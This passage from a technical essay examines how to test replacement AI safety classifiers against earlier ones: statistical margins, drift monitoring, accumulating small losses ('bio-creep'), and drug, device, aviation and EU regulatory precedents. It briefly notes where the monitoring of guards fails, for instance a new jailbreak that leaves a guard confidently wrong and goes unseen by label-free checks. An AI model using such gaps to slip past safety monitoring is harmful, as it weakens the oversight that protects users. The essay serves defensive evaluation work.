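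2. Use the regression to estimate the probability of a correct verdict for every item in the test set and in the new data. The average over each set is its estimated accuracy.
3. Test whether the estimated accuracy on the new data is lower by more than a margin. If the test rules this out, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

The crucial assumption is that the regression's probabilities are as accurate on the new data as on the old. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without knowing how the data have changed. They recommend labelling a small sample of new data from time to time and correcting the margin:

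corrected margin = margin + overestimate on the test set − overestimate on the new data.

Suppose the margin is two points, and the regression overestimates accuracy by one point on the test set and three on new traffic. The regression then underestimates the drop by two points, so the corrected margin is zero. An estimated drop of one point would correctly fail, because the true drop is three.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter without this correction and with a margin of zero. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, 93.3% of its decisions were right, and it wrongly accepted a drop in accuracy only 0.2% of the time. The comments all came from the same source as the training data, so this did not test changed traffic. The satellite-image experiments included data from other periods and regions. In nearly 29,000 comparisons, the filter never accepted a drop of more than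 three points. These comparisons reused 46 sets of images and three trained models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 29,000 separate tests would.

The filter measures overall accuracy, which a guard's misses barely affect. In practice it would monitor false alarms, and even for those a three-point drop is 15 times the 0.2-point margin. Pouget and colleagues also exclude changes in the share of each class, such as a wave of attacks, and deliberate manipulation of the data. If a new jailbreak made the guard confidently wrong, its verdict would look correct to the filter.

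The operator can also monitor without labels by continuing to run the predecessor on a random 1% of traffic. In the example, this gives about 10,000 prompts and 60 disagreements a day. A rise to 100 disagreements would be about five standard errors and a clear sign that the traffic or one of the guards has changed. The operator can then label the new disagreements to find out why. This check cannot detect attacks that both guards miss, so the operator also needs regular labelled samples and new red-teaming.

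### Ten small losses

Small losses can add up when each new guard is compared only with the one it replaces. Suppose an operator replaces its guard ten times, and each new guard misses 0.4 points more than the last. Every loss is within the one-point margin, so all ten guards can pass without any statistical error. The miss rate would still rise from 8.8% to 12.8%, which is 45% more misses.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. The FDA warned about it in 1992 and asked companies to consult the agency about which existing drug to use for comparison. Members of Congress were worried enough to request a study from their auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), according to Gladstone and Vach's *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014). GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new drugs submitted between 2002 and 2009.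 The FDA approved 18 of these drugs based mainly on non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%. Some of the comparison drugs had themselves been approved based on trials against another drug.

According to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), the GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. FDA officials told the GAO that later trials would usually keep the same comparison drug unless the newer one had proved superior, which is likely one reason for the finding. Device makers do not always keep the same comparison. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep when makers test each generation of stents or valves only against the previous one.

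Gladstone and Vach estimated the probability that a treatment that passes such a trial is worse than the old one. The median across 174 trials was 56%, assuming that 69% of the new treatments entering trials were worse and counting even trivial losses. Assuming that half were worse, the average was 36%.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's estimated effect over placebo. When each drug worked equally well in every trial, at most 6% of chains ever approved an ineffective drug. That share reached 16.3% when the proportion of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, and 48% when researchers also ignored the uncertainty in earlier estimates.

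These simulations are more reassuring for drugs than for guards. In most of them, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard, so gains and losses alternated. But an operator who compresses the current guard again each year starts from an already weakened model. The simulation closest to this case drew new drugs from a distribution centred below the current standard, while the proportion of patients who could benefit fell. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson single out, an ineffective drug was still approved in up to 23% of chains, even with the correct statistics.

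### Approval policies for medical software

Software changes far more often than drugs do. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared rules that a maker could follow under a change plan approved in advance. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five points worse and at least one was better. They compared these policies:

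- Reset tests each update against the version currently in use.
- Baseline tests it against the first version.
- BAC (bad approval count) tests it against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods.
- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) works similarly but allows more testing after an update proves superior to the current benchmark.

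In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and recovered. The table shows average final sensitivity over 50 runs.

| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
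| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset let the software get seven points worse in the first simulation. Baseline prevented that but did badly in the second, because after the early improvements, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the first one. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

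The stricter policies delay improvements. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, BAC and Reset ended with almost the same specificity, about 80%, but the average over the whole period was 75.3% under BAC and 77.0% under Reset. These policies also don't help if the ranking of versions keeps reversing as the population changes. In a simulation where this happened, BAC ended with 63% sensitivity, while the original version would have had 77%.

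### What each remedy costs

The simplest protection against ten small losses is to keep the original guard and test every successor against it. With a one-point margin, the total loss then stays below one point however many successors there are, apart from statistical errors. But early losses leave less of the margin for later successors. If two successors each lose 0.4 points, the second is 0.8 points worse than the original. Showing that this loss is less than one point takes about 62,000 harmful prompts if the two guards disagree on 4% of them, compared with 6,870 for the first successor. A third successor that loses another 0.4 points would be 1.2 points worse than the original and should fail.

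An operator planning several compressed versions can test them all against the original at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* recommends this approach for finding the shortest effective course of a drug, because testing successively shorter courses in separate trials risks bio-creep.

Shrinking the margin with each replacement limits the total loss without requiring comparison with the original classifier. If the first successor may lose 0.5 percentage points, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on, the total allowed loss never exceeds one point. But halving the margin quadruples the required sample. With 4% disagreement and no true change, the first three tests need about 9,900, 39,600 and 158,000 harmful prompts. This method is therefore practical only for a very short chain of replacements, or for ports with almost no disagreements.

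A shared error budget solves a different problem, the growing chance that one of many bad successors passes by luck. The operator can give the *r*th test an error level of

α*ᵣ* = 0.05 × 6 / (π²*r*²).

These levels add up to 5% even over infinitely many tests. The first is 3.0% and the tenth is 0.03%, so the tenth test needs about 7,300 prompts instead of 2,470. This budget does not stop losses smaller than the margin from accumulating. Ten successors that each lose 0.4 points could all pass if the operator tests each only against its immediate predecessor, so the operator also has to test against a fixed reference.

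Sun and colleagues used this combination in October 2026 for two repeatedly updated AI agents that analyse data. One decides whether two drugs are bioequivalent, and the other decides whether to launch a product feature. Before an update is deployed, a program freezes it and runs it on newly simulated data in which any positive finding would be false. The update passes only if the upper limit on its false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The upper limits get stricter with each update by the same 1/*r*² rule. A fixed standard analysis serves as the reference throughout.

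Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever deploying an agent with a false-positive rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%, regardless of how many updates there are or how the developer chooses them. Each later decision therefore has a false-positive risk of at most 4.52% + 0.5% × 95.48% ≈ 5%.

Each method was run 20 times for ten rounds, with a language model proposing the updates. The paper's method never deployed an agent above the limit. Without any check, false-positive rates reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the product agent. Reusing the same test data every round let through drug agents above 5% in a fifth of the runs. Agents deployed by the paper's method had 82% and 96% of the power that a developer who knew the exact error rates would have achieved.

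The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In 24 of 690 other scenarios, the drug agents' rate exceeded 5%, with a maximum of 5.8%. The proof also requires new data for every update, which is a harder obstacle for an operator of guards. Sun and colleagues can simulate as much data as they need, but reliably labeled harmful prompts are expensive, and prompts written by a model may not resemble real attacks.

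### When to retire the original

The original is a poor reference once a successor has clearly improved on it, as the Baseline policy showed. The operator can then make the improved guard the new reference if it has proved superior on misses and non-inferior on false alarms. Passing a non-inferiority test alone should not be enough, since that would amount to Reset. Until a new reference qualifies, each candidate should pass against both the original and the guard in use, with each test at the full error level.

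A change of policy can also make the original the wrong reference for the categories it affects, though the original can still serve for categories whose rules have not changed. For example, if the operator now wants to allow medical questions that the original blocked, the successor should no longer match the old verdicts on those questions. Changing attacks are a less obvious problem, because a successor can stay within one point of an original that no longer protects users well. The operator should therefore also set a maximum miss rate that does not depend on any earlier guard.

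Such a limit is easier to check for guards than for drugs. The GAO explains that without a placebo group, nobody can measure how much effectiveness has been lost over a chain of drugs. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's placebo trials. An operator can measure a guard's miss rate directly with labelled prompts. But a higher miss rate could come from a weaker guard or from harder prompts, so the operator has to run the original guard on the same prompts to tell which.

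That may become impossible if the original is a hosted model that the provider withdraws. Stored verdicts allow comparisons only on old prompts, which developers may have used to train later classifiers. Before the withdrawal, the operator should run both the original and the classifier that will replace it as the reference on a large new test set. Any loss between the two should count against the total allowed for the chain, so that changing the reference does not reset the accumulated loss to zero.

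## What regulators have accepted in comparable cases

An operator that repeatedly replaces its safety classifier needs a reference to compare against, a margin and a way to judge the evidence. Regulators of drugs, diagnostic equipment, medical software and aircraft have met the same needs in different ways. Only the first two cases in the table have an established number.

| Replacement | Compared with | Margin | Who chooses the margin |
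|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | Original drug | Usually 80% to 125% for the ratio of averages | The FDA |
| Scanned slides for diagnosis | Microscope | 4 percentage points | The study protocol, accepted by the FDA |
| Later test for selecting patients | Approved test | No general number | Maker and FDA, case by case |
| Updated medical software | A device already on the market | No general number | Maker, subject to FDA review |
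| Model converted for a flight computer | Trained model | Exact match or a tolerance | Applicant |
| General-purpose AI model under the EU code | A model already judged safe | "Negligible" | Developer |

### Generic drugs

The US Congress created the current route for approving generic drugs in 1984. The maker of a generic can rely on the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective, instead of repeating them. To do so, it must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the original, and that the two are bioequivalent.

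Similarly, an operator usually has red-team results and incident reports on the old classifier and would like to rely on them for the new one. But drug law requires a generic to contain the same active ingredient as the original and produce similar blood concentrations. A different molecule with the same effect is a new drug and needs its own trials. By that standard, a port resembles a generic because it keeps the same weights, and a lightly quantized copy comes close, but a distilled classifier counts as a new drug because its weights are different.

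The statute treats a drug as bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. Read literally, this definition would favor small trials, as an ordinary significance test does, because they are less likely to detect a difference. The FDA's limits of 80% and 125%, which are not in the statute, avoid this problem.

Generic drug makers test against a reference product that the FDA designates, normally the original brand. If the original is no longer on sale, the agency selects another product for the comparison. An operator has the same problem when a host withdraws the original safety classifier, but the operator has to choose the substitute reference itself.

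### Scanned slides instead of a microscope

Pathologists traditionally diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. In April 2017 the FDA allowed Philips to market the first system for making these diagnoses from scanned slides on a screen.

Innolitics' *Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main study. Sixteen pathologists at four sites read 1,992 cases, about 500 at each site. Each pathologist read their site's cases on a screen and under a microscope, at least four weeks apart. Other pathologists then compared every reading with the hospital's original diagnosis and recorded a major discordance if the difference would affect the patient's treatment.

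The study's margin, fixed in advance, required the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in major discordances to be below four percentage points. The estimated rates were 4.7% on the screen and 4.4% under the microscope. The difference between the unrounded rates was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.30 to 1.01, so the system passed. The FDA's *IntelliSite Pathology Solution (PIPS, Philips Medical Systems)* gives the same results.

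The hospitals had also used a microscope for their original diagnoses, so the study compared new–old disagreement with old–old disagreement, much as interchangeability tests in radiology do. The 0.4 points is the amount by which new–old disagreement exceeded old–old disagreement.

Four points is a wide margin for an error rate of 4.4%, since it would allow major discordances almost to double. The evidence was much better than the margin required, because an increase of 1.01 points would mean only about 23% more major discordances. For the guard in the example, a four-point margin would allow misses to rise from 352 to 512.

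The summary's account of the study gives no reason for the four-point margin, but later studies adopted it. *Digital Pathology Regulatory Considerations*, a presentation by an FDA reviewer (Cui, 2019), gives it as the criterion for comparing the two methods. Philips used it for a later version of its system, and Innolitics reports a difference of 0.1 points with an interval from −1.01 to 1.18. For a scanner from Roche's subsidiary Ventana, which the FDA cleared in 2024, Innolitics reports that agreement with the original diagnosis fell by 0.62 points, with an upper limit of 1.60 on the loss. All three systems would have passed a two-point margin, and their studies all used the microscope as the reference, which avoids bio-creep.

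The Philips study also shows how much clustering can widen a confidence interval. In 3.5% of the 7,959 pairs of readings, exactly one of the two was a major discordance. If the pairs were independent, the paired formula would give a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points. The published interval is wider, at about ±0.65 points, because four pathologists read each case and each pathologist read hundreds of cases. Treating the pairs as independent would have overstated the amount of information by a factor of about 2.5.

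Philips did not have to pass the test separately for each organ, and its study was too small for that. The largest observed difference was 1.8 points, for endocrine tissue, where major discordances rose from 4.7% on the microscope to 6.5% on the screen. With 100 cases of one organ and the same rate of disagreement, the upper confidence limit would be about three points above the observed difference, so a 1.8-point increase would fail the test.

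The summary instead examined the kinds of error that occurred with only one of the two methods. Missed thyroid cancers were among the most common of these errors on the screen, which fits the pattern in the organ table because the thyroid is an endocrine gland. The summary nevertheless concluded that the error rates were within the known variation between pathologists. An operator can also read the new errors, but variation between experts is a weak justification for worse performance in a category where misses do serious harm.

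Philips also had to show that its scanners gave consistent results. Three pathologists looked for selected tissue features in repeated scans, and the lower confidence limit on their agreement had to be at least 85%. Each pathologist's readings agreed in 92.0% of comparisons between scans from the same machine and 93.8% of comparisons between scans from different machines. Switching machines evidently added little inconsistency, so most of it probably came from the pathologists. The researchers mixed in 210 decoy images to make it harder for the pathologists to recognise the images used in the analysis.

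The FDA required the label to tell pathologists to examine the glass slide if they doubted what they saw on the screen, which kept the old method available for hard cases. An operator could similarly send prompts to the predecessor when the replacement's scores are borderline, although this would not help when a score is wrong but not borderline.

### Tests that select patients for a drug

A companion diagnostic identifies patients who are likely to benefit from a particular drug, for example by detecting a mutation in a tumour. The drug's trial usually provides the evidence for the first such test. A company that later develops a competing test can rarely repeat the trial, so it runs both tests on the same samples and reports how often they agree. The FDA judges the result case by case.

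Agreement with the old test is a substitute for better evidence about the new one. Patients whom only the new test selects may never have been in the drug's trial, in which case nobody knows whether the drug helps them. The operator of a safety classifier can label the prompts on which the old and new classifiers disagree and find out which was right, so it has less reason to rely on agreement.

The agreement rate also depends heavily on the sample. In the example, the successor flags 3,560 of the 3,648 harmful prompts that its predecessor flagged, or 97.6%. In a day of live traffic, it flags 8,390 of the 10,912 prompts that its predecessor flagged, or 76.9%. The rate is lower because most flags in live traffic are false alarms, and the two classifiers agree on those much less often. A maker could quote either figure as its "positive agreement".

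### Medical software that changes

Much of the medical software sold in the US reached the market through a procedure called 510(k). Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating AI Adaptation* that the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Showing substantial equivalence does not always involve a statistical equivalence test.

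How much evidence regulators require depends on the change. Cui warns that changing the scanner, image software or display in the Philips system may require a new submission. Philips needed one for a new display and software version within six months of the original decision. The FDA's *Special 510(k)* covers a later modification, for which Philips had to state that the intended use was unchanged. The predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one, so small losses in performance can accumulate over a series of such decisions (bio-creep).

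Wu and colleagues used public FDA documents to find out how often makers update AI devices. They identified 416 devices with 567 approvals up to July 2023. Makers had updated 101 of the devices, but reported retraining on new data for only six (1.4% of all devices). They added a new prediction task to 55.

The true number of retrained devices may be higher. Another 22 updates changed the model in unspecified ways, and if all of them involved retraining, the share would be 6.7%. The count also leaves out changes that makers released without a new submission. The count is still small compared with how often AI models are updated elsewhere, so medical regulators have little public experience with long chains of retrained models.

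One of the updates is a close precedent for a compressed guard. Caption Health, which makes ultrasound software, obtained clearance for a version of its software with a simpler network and quantization. Wu and colleagues list the change but do not describe the performance test used to support it.

They also trained models to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays from one of three hospitals, then retrained each on 5,000 images from another. On average, the AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. Every update would have passed a test that used only the new hospital's images. An operator that retrains a guard on a new kind of attack should likewise retest it on all the old ones.

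### Agreeing on the test before the update

Device makers can now ask the FDA to approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the planned changes, their risks, and how it will develop and test each change, including the acceptance criteria. If an update meets those criteria, the maker can release it without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

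The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for AISight Dx, software for viewing scanned slides, describes a plan that PathAI, the maker, requested so that it could add scanners, displays and web browsers. The scanners and displays must already have their own FDA clearance, which keeps the permitted changes narrow.

The statute behind these plans guards against gradual decline. If another device uses the software as its predicate, that device must be compared with the version the FDA cleared, not a version the maker later changed under the plan.

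The plans leave open how to choose a margin. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, reviewed the FDA's guidance and the EU's AI Act and found that neither clarifies what counts as a deterioration in performance. They recommend that makers define deterioration before approval, along with the statistical test and a rule for updates that help some groups of patients and harm others.

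An operator could write such a plan for its guard. It might allow any 8-bit copy to replace the current version if the upper limit on the increase, measured on new prompts, is below 0.5 points for misses and 0.2 points for false alarms, every slice passes, and the comparison includes the original guard. A new language or harm category would fall outside the plan. The plan would be most useful for changes the operator expects to make often, since the operator would have to justify the margins only once.

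### Aircraft models that must survive conversion

Engineers usually train a model on ordinary computers and then convert it to run on a flight computer, which may use different arithmetic. In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the applicant has to state how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. The applicant then has to verify that the conversion has not harmed the model's required properties, and measure performance on the test data again.

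If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour or performance, EASA sends it back to the learning stage for verification. An operator could apply this rule to a quantized guard, treating it as a copy if it stays within its tolerance and running the full set of tests for a new model if it doesn't. When an approved model moves to a different computer, the applicant can reuse earlier evidence about the data and training but must look again at the implementation.

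Aviation's rules for AI are still in preparation. EUROCAE (2026), a European body that writes aviation standards, lists its machine learning standard, ED-324, as under development. EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

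*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact and an approximate way to meet the requirement. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, note that EASA's paper and the draft of ED-324 cover only functions whose failure would have less severe consequences.

In the exact version, the converted model has to reproduce every output on the test data bit for bit. All earlier results on those data then apply to it unchanged.

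The approximate version leaves a margin for error introduced when the trained model is converted. Suppose the average absolute error may be at most 0.07 and the trained model's is 0.053. If conversion changes no output by more than ε = 0.017, the converted model's average error cannot exceed 0.07. The engineers who convert the model only need to compare its outputs with the trained model's, which requires no labels.

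Valot and colleagues applied this to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. The strictest requirement was that R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains, stay above 0.83. The trained model's R² was 0.841. They calculated that outputs could change by up to 0.008.

| Number format | Largest change in 4,288 outputs | Result at 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Pass |
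| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Pass |
| BF16 | 0.02 | Fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | Fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | Fail |

The limit of 0.008 appears too high. If an output's error is *e* and conversion changes the output by *c*, the new squared error is *e*² + 2*ec* + *c*². Valot and colleagues limit the average of the middle term using the model's average error, 0.017, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. But conversion could push every output further in the direction of its existing error, making every middle term positive, so none would cancel. The calculation should use the average absolute error, 0.053, which reduces the limit to about 0.003. FP16 then becomes borderline, while the two integer formats that passed still pass.

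The earlier limit on a port's disagreement rate is based on the same idea. The limit for new misses alone is about half as large, because only prompts that scored just above the threshold can become new misses.

A second study of the weight estimator, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), required an exact match. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format matched exactly. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding step, which changed some results. A stricter compiler setting restored the match.

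Even this evidence comes from a sample of 2,110 test inputs. If they were drawn at random, up to 0.14% of inputs could still give different outputs. The team presents its work as a starting point for certification. An exact match would be harder to achieve for a safety classifier on a busy server, where batch sizes vary.

### Updates under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess whether a system meets the Act's special requirements before putting it on the market. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified at the start are not substantial modifications.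 This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans.

A guard on a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, but a guard may be part of one. If the provider relied on the guard to show compliance, a replacement that misses more unsafe content could be a substantial modification. The Act sets no threshold for how much more. A provider that expects to replace the guard therefore has good reason to describe the replacement test in its original documentation.

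These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on quick tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

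The code does not define "negligible" numerically, so the developer has to set its own margin before running the tests. The condition on safeguards also matters when a developer replaces a guard, because a model with unchanged capabilities may become riskier if the new guard is weaker.

### What carries over to guards

None of these rules sets a numerical margin for a language-model guard, and their sampling methods carry over only in part. For scanners and generic drugs, a random sample of past cases is a reasonable guide to future ones, because tumours and patients do not seek out weaknesses as attackers do. EASA comes closest to addressing attackers, since it asks in its concept paper for "adversarial" test cases that might disrupt the model. But a guard has to accept almost any text, while the helicopter model has only 14 flight parameters as inputs, each with a known range. The helicopter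 system can also declare its estimate invalid when a value falls outside its range.

A generic drug's reference product also stays useful as a comparator for longer than an old safety classifier does, because a classifier can become less effective as people learn to evade it.

In the medical precedents, someone other than the applicant can reject the evidence, and an operator can copy that feature regardless of these differences. Philips could not widen its margin after seeing the results and still count on the FDA's approval. An operator usually chooses the margin, gathers the prompts, runs the test and keeps the savings. It can give the test plan to a reviewer who does not share in those savings and can block the release, and it should do so before running either guard on the test prompts.
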